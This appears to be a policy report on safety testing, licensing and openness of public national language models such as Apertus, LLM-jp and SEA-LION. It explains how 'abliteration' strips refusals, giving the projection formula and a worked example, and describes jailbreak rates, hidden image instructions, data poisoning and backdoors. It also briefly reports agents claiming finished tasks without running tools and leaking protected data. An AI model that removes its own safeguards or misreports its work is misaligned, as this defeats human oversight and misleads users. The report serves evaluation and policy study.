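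The scores are also probably too high. An automatic classifier, Llama Guard 3, judged whether the answers were safe, and the researchers checked it against human labels for 1,462 Bulgarian and 1,225 German answers. Its accuracy, averaged equally across safe and unsafe answers, was 52.5 percent in Bulgarian and 57.4 percent in German. A classifier that called everything safe would get 50 percent, so Llama Guard 3 missed most of the answers that people considered unsafe. Differences of a point or two between models mean little, although LLäMmlein's gap is probably real.

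Liu and colleagues tested models on the 336 Japanese questions in the AnswerCarefully test set. GPT-5.4 graded the answers from 1 to 5, with higher scores for safer and more careful answers. At the medium reasoning setting, the two LLM-jp-4 models scored 3.69 and 3.70, and gpt-oss-20b scored 3.55. The closed models scored clearly higher, with 4.00 for GPT-4o and 4.43 for GPT-5.4, though GPT-5.4 may have graded its own answers too generously.

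### What happens to safety when developers adapt a model to a language

Training a model from scratch is expensive, so many national projects further train an existing model on local text. Chae and colleagues tested whether such models understand their home countries better and whether they are still safe. They compared eight "sovereign" models with two American baselines, GPT-4o and Llama3-8B, in English, French, Chinese, Korean, Thai and Norwegian. Companies built all the sovereign models except AI Sweden's Nordic-Llama3-8B.

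To test cultural knowledge, the researchers collected 100 to 227 multiple-choice questions per language, mostly from citizenship tests, school exams and civil service exams. They ran each model five times and averaged the results. GPT-4o scored highest in every language except Chinese, where Alibaba's two Qwen2 models led with 85.3 percent. In Korean, GPT-4o answered 87.6 percent correctly, compared with 71.7 percent for Naver's HyperClovaX and 44.8 percent for LG's Exaone 3.

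Fifteen native speakers then rated the models' writing from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written it. The models answered open-ended questions on subjects such as taboos, traditions and food, and continued passages from well-known novels. HyperClovaX did better on these tasks than on the exam. Its Korean stories scored 4.7 for cultural fit, compared with 4.3 for GPT-4o's, but GPT-4o scored higher on the questions.

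Developers adapted two of the models from Llama3-8B, one for Thai and one for the Nordic languages. Neither beat Llama3-8B on the exam or on cultural fit in its target language. The ratings below are for the open-ended questions.

| Language | Model | Exam questions correct | Fluency | Cultural fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thai | Llama3-8B | 47.1% | 1.0 | 3.5 |
| Thai | Typhoon-Llama3-8B | 45.8% | 3.0 | 3.0 |
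| Norwegian | Llama3-8B | 62.4% | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| Norwegian | Nordic-Llama3-8B | 61.4% | 1.3 | 1.8 |

Typhoon writes much better Thai than the original Llama but doesn't seem to know more about Thailand. The Nordic model did no better on the exam, and the raters scored it lower. It might do better in Swedish, which the study didn't test. The study had 15 raters for six languages, an average of two or three per language, so small differences in the ratings are unreliable.

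Chae and colleagues wrote ten harmful requests, two each on crime, exploitation or abuse, hate speech, self-harm or dangerous advice, and sensitive history. They combined each request with 75 jailbreaks from a single attack tool, producing 750 outputs per model. Llama3-8B gave harmful answers to 15.6 percent of these prompts, and its Thai and Nordic derivatives did so about two to three times as often. Rates for models from smaller companies with mainly domestic customers ranged from 32.2 to 73.6 percent. Some models also gave harmful answers without any jailbreak.

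This is the clearest warning for national projects in the evidence, because the adapted models and the original share a starting point. But the 750 outputs come from only ten requests, so a model that handles two of them badly could fail up to 150 times. The researchers also acknowledge that another attack tool might have produced a different ranking.

The study also doesn't show whether the adapted models lost Meta's refusals through fine-tuning or started from the base version of Llama and never had any. Chae and colleagues found no documented safety measures for either Typhoon or the Nordic model. Developers could try to preserve existing refusals with gentler training or by mixing in safety examples, but a model built on the base version needs a full round of safety post-training.

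Results for BgGPT, which builds on Gemma 2, suggest that adapting a model to a new language need not make it unsafe. Its largest version ranked second to Claude 3.7 in the Bulgarian part of *Schützen*. That test used no standard jailbreaks and didn't include Gemma 2 for comparison, so BgGPT could still be less safe than the model it came from. Any team that adapts a model could check this with little effort by running the same tests on the original and adapted versions, in English and in the new language.

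The models in Chae and colleagues' study are now old, and the 2025 failure rates don't apply to newer ones such as LG's K-EXAONE 2.0. The risk from adaptation probably still applies to the SEA-LION versions built on other developers' models, and to any version of Apertus trained further for another language.

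## Who tests a public model before release, and for what?

The developers of a public model do most of the testing before its release. Before releasing Apertus, the Swiss team tried by hand to get it to give dangerous or damaging answers. For version 1.5, the team also gave access to three outside organisations, two of which belong to the Swiss defence department. South Korea's government tests the models in its national contest to decide which teams to keep supporting, and safety plays little visible part in the scoring.

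### How the Apertus team tested its first version

Benchmarks such as HarmBench use fixed prompts and automatic scoring. In manual testing, a person reads the answers, follows up on them and judges whether they would help someone cause harm. Hernández-Cano and colleagues tested both chat models from the first Apertus release this way, focusing on problems recently reported with leading models.

The description of each risk included a user, what the user wants, and the legitimate uses the model should still allow, such as a novelist putting a chemical weapon in a thriller.

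| Risk | Scenario | What the team found | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons | A moderately skilled user wants to make one | Fragments of instructions with alarming ingredients, but nothing more useful than other quick sources | Sufficiently mitigated |
| Dual use | A user wants military tactics for combat | Fairly detailed general military knowledge, but no usable tactics | Sufficiently mitigated |
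| Influence operations in small languages | A user produces disinformation in a language that Apertus writes better than other models | Common detectors flagged the text, and in the smallest languages readers could spot the errors | Sufficiently mitigated |
| Medical misinformation | A user wants confirmation of a dangerous belief | The model mostly resisted, but less well in smaller languages | No reason to block release |
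| Claims about private persons | A user asks about someone and acts on an invented answer | The model consistently refused, but less reliably if the name resembled a public figure's | Sufficiently mitigated |

Several prompts contained a false or dangerous assumption, including questions about why crushed porcelain is good in breast milk and how to use bleach to cure a virus.

The team ran the weapons tests on a jailbroken version of Apertus so that refusals wouldn't hide its capabilities. They asked it for instructions for making weapons at home. They also gave it instructions that experts consider dangerous and asked what would happen if someone followed them. Apertus didn't identify any of these as a way to make a weapon and gave only general safety warnings. This is somewhat reassuring, because a model that can't distinguish a working recipe from a useless one can't do much to help an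 attacker correct mistakes.

The team concluded that nothing it found justified delaying the release. But it didn't publish the number of attempts, so outsiders can't tell how strong the evidence from a clean result is. If a prompt succeeds with probability p, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5 percent gives p ≈ 3/n, so the true success rate could still be about 10 percent after 30 failed attempts and about 1 percent after 300.

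Hernández-Cano and colleagues credit 19 people with the Apertus evaluations as a whole. All of them worked on the project, and several also helped with pretraining or post-training. They knew the model well but also had an interest in seeing it released. In its safety statement, the team leaves some of the testing to deployers, telling them to test Apertus further before they use it.

Testing continued after the release, when the team opened a public repository where anyone can report bad outputs. According to EPFL, user reports on the first version mostly described answers breaking down in long conversations, especially ones that switched between languages, a problem the benchmarks had missed. The team now measures repetition automatically.

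### What changed for version 1.5

The team now tests every release candidate by hand, and its safety and security lead recommends whether to release it. The testers work in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian. They chose Serbian because it is a smaller language with a different alphabet and has many speakers in Switzerland.

For risks that involve malicious users, the team also tests an "abliterated" copy of each model, meaning one with its refusals removed. The method comes from Arditi and colleagues (2024), who found that refusal depends largely on a single direction in a model's internal calculations. While a model processes text, it represents the text as long lists of numbers, or vectors. To find the direction, a researcher averages the vectors for harmful requests, subtracts the average for harmless ones, and scales the result to length 1. Call this r. The researcher then removes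 r from every vector x:

x′ = x − (r · x) r

With only two numbers per vector, for example, r might be (0.6, 0.8) and x might be (5, 10). Then r · x = 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 10 = 11, and subtracting 11r from x gives x′ = (5 − 6.6, 10 − 8.8) = (−1.6, 1.2). Because x′ has no component along r, later steps no longer receive the signal to refuse. The model keeps most of its other knowledge, and testers can see how it would answer someone who had removed the refusals.

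The abliterated models wrote realistic-looking weapon recipes, but EPFL reports that none of those examined contained enough information to build a weapon at home or added anything to what is already on the web. The scenario excluded biological weapons, which require special equipment to make, and nuclear weapons, whose parts are hard to get. EPFL considers tests for these weapons important for frontier models but not a main concern for a medium-sized model like Apertus. Its overview still lists this whole category of weapons as evaluated. Biology is probably the most important omission, because version 1.5 answers slightly more hazardous-knowledge questions correctly than its predecessor.

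The team used cases based on published Swiss Supreme Court rulings, which describe clearly illegal conduct, to test whether the model would assist sexual abuse, including of children. Version 1.5 refused considerably more often than version 1. The abliterated copy of version 1.5 was no more compliant than other abliterated models of its size that anyone can download.

Because the new version accepts images, the testers also hid instructions in pictures, for example as white text on a white background. The model didn't follow them. It repeated few of the false political stories the testers tried, and showed little bias on disputed territories.

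The model performed worst in Serbian. It refused weapons requests less often, didn't consistently warn users about harmful health advice, and didn't reliably reject a false claim that someone faced a lawsuit. Serbian is the only smaller language among the five tested, which don't include Romansh, one of Switzerland's national languages. The results in German or French are therefore weak evidence of how the model behaves in most of the languages it supports.

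The test for influence operations is also easy to pass. The testers couldn't produce text in smaller languages that got past common free detectors, but social media users don't usually run posts through a detector. The first version's clumsy writing gave readers another way to recognise its text, but that may be changing. When bilingual raters scored translations from German into Sursilvan, a variety of Romansh, the smaller model's average rose from 51.8 to 77.1 out of 100. This improvement helps Romansh speakers but could also make fake posts more convincing.

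### What the tests leave out

EPFL compares its tests with two standard lists of AI risks, one from the US standards agency NIST and one from the industry group MLCommons, and marks several gaps. The last two rows below come from the test descriptions.

| Area | What is missing |
|---|---|
| Unhealthy relationships between people and AI | The team didn't finish adding the planned benchmark in time |
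| Suicide and self-harm | HarmBench covers part of it; the team withheld its manual results because it couldn't be sure they measured the right thing |
| Financial, legal and electoral advice | No specific tests |
| Nonviolent crime | Very little, because laws differ between countries |
| Making biological and nuclear weapons | Outside the scenario |
| Fine-tuning on dangerous material | Not among the manual tests |

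The missing self-harm result matters because public chatbots already use Apertus, and under its charter it should direct people at risk to professional help. Withholding an unreliable result is better than publishing it, but a service that expects vulnerable users would have to run its own tests.

The last gap matters most for an open-weight model. Testing a model after abliteration, which suppresses its refusals, reveals the knowledge it already has but not what an attacker could add by training it further on, say, laboratory protocols or working attack code.

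Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, it tested how dangerous it could make the model in biology and cybersecurity through further training. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the methods. For biology, OpenAI used reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating a threat and let the model browse the web. For cybersecurity, it trained the model on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model had to break into practice systems.

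The resulting models still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below "High" in both fields under its Preparedness Framework, a written policy on dangerous capabilities. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss added at most a little biological capability. The researchers write that these results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

OpenAI was judging its own product, and its conclusion depended on which other models existed in 2025. The method still gives a better estimate of the worst case than abliteration does. The Apertus team could try it on a smaller scale, since Jaggi, one of its leaders, has already run fine-tuning attacks on small models.

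### What would stop a release?

EPFL states that a single risk can block the release of an Apertus model if it is both likely and severe, though outsiders can't check how the Apertus team applies this written rule. EPFL doesn't publish the criteria for the manual tests, because they could help malicious users, but it offers the full review on request.

The published decisions depend heavily on comparisons with other models. Orange Cyberdefense Switzerland, a security company, found version 1.5 somewhat useful for cyberattacks, but much less useful than other common open-weight models. It also found the model's output format too unreliable to automate attacks. The team saw no reason to block the release. The team also accepted the weaknesses on health advice and claims about private persons, partly because it considered Apertus better than other widely used open-weight models.

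This argument about marginal risk is sensible when applied to malicious users, since an attacker who can download a more capable model gains little from Apertus. But the standard falls whenever another developer releases a more dangerous model, and if every developer reasons this way, none of them ever has to stop releasing models.

The argument works less well for people who use a model in good faith. Someone who asks a local authority's chatbot in Serbian about a home remedy didn't choose the model and probably doesn't know which one it is. If the answer harms them, it doesn't help that other models would have done worse. For these risks, a fixed standard would make more sense, such as a maximum rate of harmful answers in every language a service offers.

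### South Korea's contest

South Korea's science ministry instead evaluates models to decide which teams to keep in its program. It began with five teams in 2025. In January 2026 it eliminated the teams led by Naver Cloud and NC AI, then let the startup Motif Technologies join through an extra selection round. In August it eliminated Motif and kept LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage.

Lee reports how the ministry scored the four models in the second stage. The last column shows the gap between the best and the worst team.

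| Category | Maximum points | Average score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 40 | 22.5 | 4.0 |
| Expert assessment | 35 | 28.8 | 2.4 |
| User evaluation | 25 | 17.6 | 5.0 |

Motif scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, well ahead of Upstage (37), SK Telecom (35) and LG (31). But it finished last overall in the contest, and on 27 August it announced a formal objection. *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026) reports the company's complaint that its 16-point lead over LG on the index shrank to about four points in the contest scoring.

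The index counted for 25 of the 40 benchmark points. If the ministry treated it as a score out of 100, each index point was worth a quarter of a contest point. Motif would then have received 11.75 points, Upstage 9.25, SK Telecom 8.75 and LG 7.75. The gap in the user evaluation was 5 points, enough to cancel Motif's lead over any of its rivals.

The ministry had raised the weight of usability within the expert assessment from 10 to 15 points to make practical use count for more, and it said the companies had agreed to the criteria. Vice minister Ryu Je-myung said Motif had strong technology but did somewhat worse on usability and applicability. Giving usability more weight is reasonable for a model that businesses and public offices are supposed to use. Keeping the individual scores secret is harder to defend, since outsiders can't check how the experts reached their judgments.

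Motif said it didn't want to be reinstated, but it asked for detailed scores, the reasons behind the expert ratings, and whether users had known which company made each model. The ministry promised a final decision within 15 days. The elimination stood, and at the end of September Nam still listed LG, SK Telecom and Upstage as the only remaining teams.

Safety may have counted toward the decision. The ministry praised LG's model for "reliability and risk management", and LG advanced despite the lowest index score. But none of the three main categories is about safety, and the ministry hasn't said how many points risk management was worth.

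Even if the experts did consider safety, adding up points is a poor way to deal with serious risks, because a team can make up for a dangerous weakness with better mathematics or a more pleasant chat service. Under the Apertus rule, one severe and likely risk is enough to stop a release. The ministry could combine the two approaches by requiring every model to pass a safety test before scoring begins.

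The ministry can still change the system. In August, science minister Bae Kyung-hoon said the evaluation was "lagging behind global standards", and the ministry had not yet settled the scoring for the third round. In late September, he promised to complete that round as planned.

### Who gets to see the results?

South Korea also has an AI Safety Institute, which tests models separately from the contest. It opened in November 2024 and kept its results almost entirely private. The journalist 이 (2026) reports in *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다…AI안전연구소, 모델 성적표 공개 기조로* that the institute decided in June 2026 to publish them step by step.

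In May the institute published a list of 42 Korean and foreign models that it had tested between January 2025 and April 2026. The list gave little more than the models' names and what the institute had tested them for. Kakao's Kanana was one of the few models whose safety evaluation results were public.

Its first detailed report, written with Singapore's AI safety institute, followed on 15 June. The two institutes tested whether AI agents leak sensitive data while following ordinary instructions. Some agents did their tasks well but looked up or passed on data they should have protected, and some reported finishing a task without running the necessary tools. The report identifies the models only as A, B and C, so a company that wants to buy one can't tell which is safer.

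The institute's director, Kim Myung-joo, said it would publish as much as possible in future unless the company refuses, and might still hide some names. Developers with the worst results can therefore stay out of view by refusing. The institute also belongs to a research body under the science ministry, which runs the national contest. People in the industry said the earlier secrecy probably came partly from reluctance to show how far Korean models, including those in the contest, lag behind the big foreign ones. The ministry could address both problems by requiring publication from teams that receive public chips.

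Commercial labs have begun to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) describes its agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organizations publish independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

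Evaluators' right to publish their findings matters as much as their access to the model. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a clause allowing a developer to withdraw can keep bad findings from the public, who would learn only that a review took place. It recommends detailed public reports at least every three months and suggests that evaluators state whether any redactions affect their conclusions. Such reports take more work and can reveal weaknesses to attackers.

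The outside testers of Apertus had unusually good access, because the team gave them copies of the models with the refusals removed, but the public learned much less. EPFL summarises Orange Cyberdefense's findings. The Cyber-Defence Campus, part of the defence department, also tested the model's ability to support cyberattacks, and EPFL says only that its own security team saw no increased risk in the findings. Spiez Lab, the government's laboratory for chemical, biological and nuclear protection, received early access to assess the weapons risk, but EPFL gives no separate account of its conclusions. All three organisations are independent of the universities, but two belong to the state that funds the model. Their independence would be more useful if they published their own summaries, without the dangerous details.

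Outside testers can find faults that developers miss. A month before the release, about 50 engineers and experts from 15 other organisations checked whether version 1.5 was ready to use. One organisation, OnPrem.ai, found that a wrong setting let the larger model make up the result of a tool call. The team corrected the setting before release.

The safety results also came late. When version 1.5 came out in July, Swiss AI promised a technical report in the coming weeks. EPFL published the report, with the safety findings, in October, after Proton had added the model to its assistant in September. Deployers could have planned better if the team had published even a short list of known weaknesses, such as those in Serbian, with the weights.

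Users also need to know that their model is the one the evaluators tested. *Silent Updates* (2026) looked at nine companies that serve their own models. Many publish extensive safety evaluations, but none lets an outsider verify that the version answering a request is the one in the safety report. Open weights make this easier to fix. If the Apertus testers published a hash of the files they tested, anyone could check their download against it. Someone who uses Apertus through a hosting company would still have to trust the host, which may run a compressed copy or an older version.

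## Can a licence prevent misuse?

A licence can't stop someone from misusing a downloaded model in private. It can give the developer grounds to act against identifiable companies and hosts, and honest users can learn from it what the developer considers unacceptable. Most of the public projects use standard open-source licences without limits on use. The Apertus team adds a use policy, but people can get copies of the model without agreeing to it.

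### The licences in use

A licence lets others use a work under conditions set by its owner. Standard open-source licences have few conditions, and neither Apache 2.0 nor MIT limits what people use a model for. Apache 2.0 lets anyone run, change, share and sell a model if they pass on the licence and existing notices and say which files they changed. The MIT licence requires little more than keeping the copyright notice.

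Responsible AI Licences (RAIL) forbid specific uses. An early one covered BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights that the BigScience research collaboration trained on a French public supercomputer and released in 2022. Its bans included using BLOOM to exploit minors, give medical advice or spread false information to harm someone. Anyone who passed on the model, or a new model based on it, had to impose the same bans on the next user. Public money paid for much of BLOOM's computing, so publicly supported developers haven't always chosen unrestricted licences.

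Company licences often combine bans on certain uses with commercial conditions. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* requires distributors to include Meta's copyright notice and all users to follow a separate use policy. A company also needs Meta's individual permission if its products had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before the model's release. Companies that pass the limit later aren't affected. The permission requirement restricts a few very large rivals but doesn't address misuse.

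The use policy also mixes the two purposes. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* bans fake reviews and requires developers to tell end users about known dangers of their systems. But it withholds the rights to Llama 4's multimodal models from companies based in the European Union. Those companies may use someone else's product that contains the models, but they can't build their own products with them.

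### Why LLM-jp chose Apache 2.0

Liu and colleagues make a practical case for Apache 2.0. Researchers and companies already know the licence, so they can adopt LLM-jp-4 without paying a lawyer to study new terms. Restrictions on use would add legal costs and may not prevent misuse, because people who intend harm can ignore them. Broad or vague bans would mainly burden people who want to comply, since they would have to work out whether the licence allows their project, and some would drop it to be safe.

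Another Japanese licence shows how this can happen. The company Preferred Networks developed PLaMo 3 NICT with a public institute, the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology. The licence in Preferred Networks' *PLaMo 3 NICT 2604 31B Base* forbids spreading false information, damaging anyone's reputation and any other action that the company "reasonably determines to be inappropriate". A researcher could break the first rule by publishing fake news written by the model so that others can train detectors, and a journalist could break the second by using the model to help expose a company. Neither can tell from the licence whether Preferred Networks would object.

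The objection that people who intend harm will ignore a licence is weaker. Fraudsters ignore laws against fraud, but those laws still let the police and courts act against them. Licence restrictions give the developer a similar power, although a university has no investigators to find out who has broken the licence.

The law already covers most serious misuse. Someone who writes phishing emails with LLM-jp-4 commits the same crime regardless of the licence. Licence restrictions are therefore most useful against uses that are harmful but legal. BLOOM's ban on medical advice, for example, could matter in a country with no rules for medical chatbots.

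Liu and colleagues also distinguish between what the licence permits and what users ought to do. They expect users to respect copyright and human rights, avoid defamation, involve qualified experts in professional judgments and check the model's answers before relying on them. This distinction is sensible, but the list is in a research paper that many users will never open. LLM-jp could reach more of them with a short notice on the download page, without changing the licence.

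### What a restriction can achieve

The main argument for restrictions is that the developer can enforce them. If a user breaks the PLaMo terms, Preferred Networks can end the licence immediately, and the user must then delete every copy and pay for any damage to the company. LLM-jp has no such claim against someone who keeps the Apache notices and uses the model to harass people. A web host may also respond faster to a complaint if the model's owner can cite a broken licence term.

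Licence restrictions can also work without a lawsuit. Large companies usually have lawyers check the licences of the software they use. An engineer whose manager asks for a system the licence prohibits can point to the clause, which is easier than arguing about ethics. A university that doesn't want its model used for such systems gives up this influence if it relies on general law alone.

To enforce a licence restriction, the developer has to learn about the misuse, identify the person responsible, show that the terms bind them, and get a court or host to act. The developer usually won't learn about the misuse if the person runs the model on their own computer, because the developer never sees the prompts or the answers.

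Meta's experience shows both the uses and the limits of enforcement. In March 2023, after the weights of its first LLaMA model leaked, Meta sent a copyright complaint to the code-sharing site GitHub, which removed a program for downloading them. The complaint concerned unauthorised copying rather than a forbidden use, and the weights kept circulating elsewhere. In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers with military links had adapted Llama 2 for military intelligence work. Meta said this was unauthorised and broke its use policy, but it could not take the model back.

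Enforcement also depends on whether copyright protects a model's weights. Lawyers disagree about this because a training program sets the weights, and no person writes them. If copyright applies, the owner can act against anyone who copies the weights outside the terms of the licence. If it doesn't, the licence works mainly as a contract, which binds only those who agreed to it and may not cover someone who got the model from a friend.

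Restrictions probably work best against companies that offer a model to the public, since these companies are easy to identify and find and have customers to lose. A public developer could require them to run a guardrail without restricting private use or research. The model would then fail to meet the usual definition of open source, which rules out limits on use, and it might lose the lighter treatment that EU law gives open-source models.

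### What the public projects chose

The table compares the terms. PLaMo is a company's model, but a public institute took part in its development.

| Model | Licence | What else the developer asks of users |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 | Apache 2.0 | Accept a use policy; share an email address and username |
| LLM-jp-4 | Apache 2.0 | Take responsibility for ethical use, as described in the paper |
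| Prelude 9B | Apache 2.0 | Use the unfinished versions for research, not in products |
| EuroLLM-9B | Apache 2.0 | Share contact information (as of April 2025) |
| SEA-LION | Depends on the parent model | For version 4.5, add safety training |
| PLaMo 3 NICT | Company licence | Accept a list of bans; register before commercial use |

The two Japanese models' licences differ more from each other than LLM-jp-4's does from the European ones. PLaMo's licence treats all use except personal and academic use as commercial, including work inside an organisation. A company with annual revenue above 1 billion yen must negotiate a separate licence. Preferred Networks limits its liability for damage caused by PLaMo to 500 yen, unless it acted intentionally or with gross negligence. It accepts no liability to business users. The company can also change the terms after giving notice. LLM-jp-4 uses Apache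 2.0, which grants permanent rights, so LLM-jp can't later withdraw permission from people who comply with the licence.

The South Korean finalists are companies, so they have a commercial reason to restrict use. Before its contest models, LG AI Research released EXAONE 3.5 and 4.0 under licences that barred commercial use. Such terms protect revenue but do little to prevent harassment or fraud by individuals.

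Licence terms also have little connection with how much safety training a model has had. OpenEuroLLM publishes Prelude with no safety training under Apache 2.0, which allows every use. EuroLLM uses the same licence for its 9-billion-parameter base model, while warning that the model may produce harmful content because it hasn't been aligned to human preferences. Deployers therefore can't treat a permissive licence as a sign that the developer considers the model safe.

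### Access forms and use policies

Developers who don't want to write a new licence can make users fill in a form before they download the model. Hugging Face, where most of these projects publish their weights, lets developers require users to log in, share contact details and accept conditions. For the first Apertus, Swiss AI used the form to collect the user's name, country and affiliation, and recorded their location from their IP address. For version 1.5, it collects only an email address and username.

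A registration form does little to keep out someone who gives false details. But it records that a user accepted the terms, which would help the developer if the licence turned out to be enforceable only as a contract. The developer could also use the contact details to warn honest deployers about a serious fault in the weights, although those deployers give up some privacy by providing them.

EPFL describes Apertus 1.5 as an Apache 2.0 release for research and commercial use, but users must accept both that licence and an Acceptable Use Policy on the download page. The policy for the first version contained an obligation that Apache 2.0 doesn't. According to a user who quotes it on the Open Source Initiative's forum, anyone using the model agreed to protect ETH Zurich and EPFL against claims from third parties over that use. If a small company put Apertus in a chatbot and a customer sued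 the universities, the company could have had to cover the universities' costs. OpenAI's policy for gpt-oss, which another user quotes for comparison, requires only that people obey the law.

Swiss AI once promised Apertus users an output filter for deletion requests. On the download page for the first version, *Apertus 70B 2509*, it still advises users to apply the filter every six months, but also says "Currently no output filter is provided". For the current version, 1.5, Swiss AI instead tells users to download new weights every six months.

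Swiss AI "strongly" advises both steps but doesn't require them, so a user who ignores the advice doesn't break a contract. Any duty to act has to come from data protection law. The first policy describes each user as an "independent controller", the legal term for someone who decides why and how to process personal data. A company whose Apertus chatbot reveals a home address may therefore be legally responsible for the disclosure, even though it never saw the deletion requests sent to the developers.

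Replacing the weights also takes more work than adding a filter. A newsroom that has fine-tuned Apertus on its own articles would have to repeat the fine-tuning and testing with each new version. Many deployers will probably put this off, leaving the deleted details in use. Swiss AI could make compliance easier by publishing the promised filter as well.

### How a parent model's licence carries over

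Developers who build on an existing model can pass on only the rights they have. They can add conditions to their own changes if the original model is under Apache 2.0, but they can't remove restrictions imposed by another model's licence. A national project can therefore pay for all the further training and still have to follow a foreign company's licence terms.

AI Singapore has built SEA-LION models on parents from four developers, with different results:

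| SEA-LION model | Parent | Licence |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-SEA-LION-v3-70B | Meta's Llama 3.1 | Llama 3.1 Community License |
| Gemma-SEA-LION-v3-9B-IT | Google's Gemma 2 | Gemma Community License |
| Apertus-SEA-LION-v4-8B-IT | Apertus 1 | Apache 2.0 |
| Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT | Alibaba's Qwen3.6 | MIT |

AI Singapore says it uses the MIT licence "as much as possible", but warns that the parent model's terms may prevent this. The research paper *SEA-LION* announces models built on Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 under a "fully open MIT license", so that everyone can use them without restrictions. But the model pages, AI Singapore's *Llama-SEA-LION-v3-70B* and *Gemma-SEA-LION-v3-9B-IT* (2025), list Meta's and Google's licences. A company that read only the paper could unknowingly break their terms. AI Singapore tells users to rely on the model pages.

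A project can avoid the licence terms inherited from its base model by switching to another one. TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025) reports that AI Singapore built a new version on Qwen3-32B, with technical support from Alibaba. Qwen3-32B is licensed under Apache 2.0, so Meta's conditions no longer apply, whether or not they were the reason for the switch. Singapore still depends on a foreign company for its next base model, and Alibaba could release future models under stricter terms.

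Permissive terms leave more of the safety work to users. In *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*, AI Singapore says it hasn't aligned the model for safety or tested it against adversarial prompts. It asks users to do their own safety training and disclaims liability for any damage. A business can still legally put the model into a product without doing that training.

Licence terms can also apply to models trained on another model's output. Under the PLaMo licence, a model trained on PLaMo's answers counts as a derived model, even if it contains none of the original weights. It must keep the same conditions and have "PLaMo" in its name. LLM-jp avoids these obligations by excluding training data generated by models under such terms.

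The Apertus use policy, by contrast, doesn't reliably carry over to copies and modified versions of the model. The Hugging Face user andreasmartin offers *apertus-v1.5-8b-text*, a smaller version without image and sound input, and requires people to accept the same policy, though approval is automatic. Another copy, *Apertus 8B 2509 ungated* (2025), has no acceptance form, as its name indicates. On the download site Ollama, AI Singapore's *Apertus-SEA-LION-v4-8B-IT* (2026) lists only the Apache 2.0 licence, and anyone can download and start the model with one command.

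A user on the Open Source Initiative's forum argues that people who receive such a copy under Apache 2.0 need to follow only that licence. The person who first accepted the Swiss policy may still have to follow it. This is one user's interpretation, not a court ruling, but it fits the way Apache 2.0 normally works. If this interpretation is right, the Swiss team's extra terms bind mainly people who download the model from the official page.

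## Does publishing everything make a model safer or easier to trust?

Publishing everything makes a model easier to study, but outsiders still can't confirm that the published weights came from the published data. It also helps attackers, mostly by giving them the weights. Supporters of fully open models often promise greater benefits, usually by comparing the models with open-source software.

### The comparison with open-source software

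Anyone can read the code of open-source software, and programmers have a saying that with enough reviewers every bug is easy to find. Anyone can also rebuild the program. With a "reproducible build", the same source code produces exactly the same file on another computer, so a user who gets a different file knows that something is wrong.

Public developers and the press have made similar claims about Apertus. Before the first release, EPFL promised in *A language model built for the public good* that the training data would be "transparent and reproducible". At the launch, BetaNews reported in *New fully open and transparent large language model launches* that the model's transparency ensured "full reproducibility of the training process". In its report on version 1.5, EPFL writes that readers can trace every claim to published files.

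Zingg and colleagues dispute the comparison in an October 2026 paper. All four work at ETH Zurich, one of the two universities behind Apertus, but none is listed as a contributor to version 1.5. One, Martin Vechev, helped develop Bulgaria's BgGPT, which has open weights and closed data. Zingg and colleagues point out that the saying about reviewers is disputed even for software. Serious bugs have survived for years in popular open-source programs, and one study found no significant difference between open and closed software in the number or severity of flaws.

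### Four kinds of adversary

Whether openness helps depends on who is attacking. Zingg and colleagues distinguish four adversaries and argue that publishing source code can help defend software against all of them, but that the same is not true of language models.

| Adversary | What they might do |
|---|---|
| Hostile user | Jailbreak the model, or hide instructions on a web page that someone else's AI agent will read |
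| Outside poisoner | Post harmful text where developers collect training data, or offer an altered copy of the model under its original name |
| Insider | Add training examples that make the model write insecure code |
| Dishonest developer | Publish a model that secretly works against its users, for example by sending their data to the developer |

Poisoned training text can create a backdoor, which is harmful behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a certain trigger. Ordinary tests are therefore likely to miss it.

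There is no sign that any public developer has been dishonest, but a government that adopts another country's model has good reason to ask for more than the developer's assurance. AI Singapore, for example, chose Apertus because it knew what data had gone into the model, but it knew this only from what the Swiss team had published.

### Why a model is harder to check than a program

Rebuilding a program from its source code usually takes little computing time and can produce an identical file. Retraining the larger Apertus model would take millions of GPU hours and almost certainly produce different weights, even with the same data and code, so a mismatch would not prove that the released weights came from different data or code.

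Publishing a model's weights and training data doesn't make hidden behaviour easy to find. Nobody can work out what a single weight does the way a programmer can usually work out what a line of code does, and the training data is far too large to read. A few poisoned documents can be enough to plant a backdoor, and they don't have to contain the harmful behaviour word for word. However, attackers also find it hard to predict exactly what a poisoned document will teach the model.

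A software company can often fix a fault by changing a few lines and sending out an update, but a model has no faulty line to change. Fine-tuning may remove the bad behaviour or only make it harder to detect, and the only reliable repair is to retrain the model from scratch. Even then, the new version may not reach everyone who has a copy of the old one.

Model updates also differ from software updates in whom they protect. Someone who installs a security update for a web browser makes their own computer safer. But if a model can be prompted to explain how to make a weapon, the likely victims are people who have never used it and have nothing to update. The person who wants the weapon will keep the old version, so these victims would be no safer even if every careful deployer installed the new weights.

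### Who gains from open weights, data and code

The effects differ between the three things a developer can publish.

| Published | What attackers gain | What defenders gain |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Stronger jailbreaks, removal of refusals, and a copy nobody can monitor or withdraw | Scans for hidden behaviour, and the freedom to add their own safety training |
| Data | A way to find languages with little safety training | Searches for personal data, propaganda and leaked test questions |
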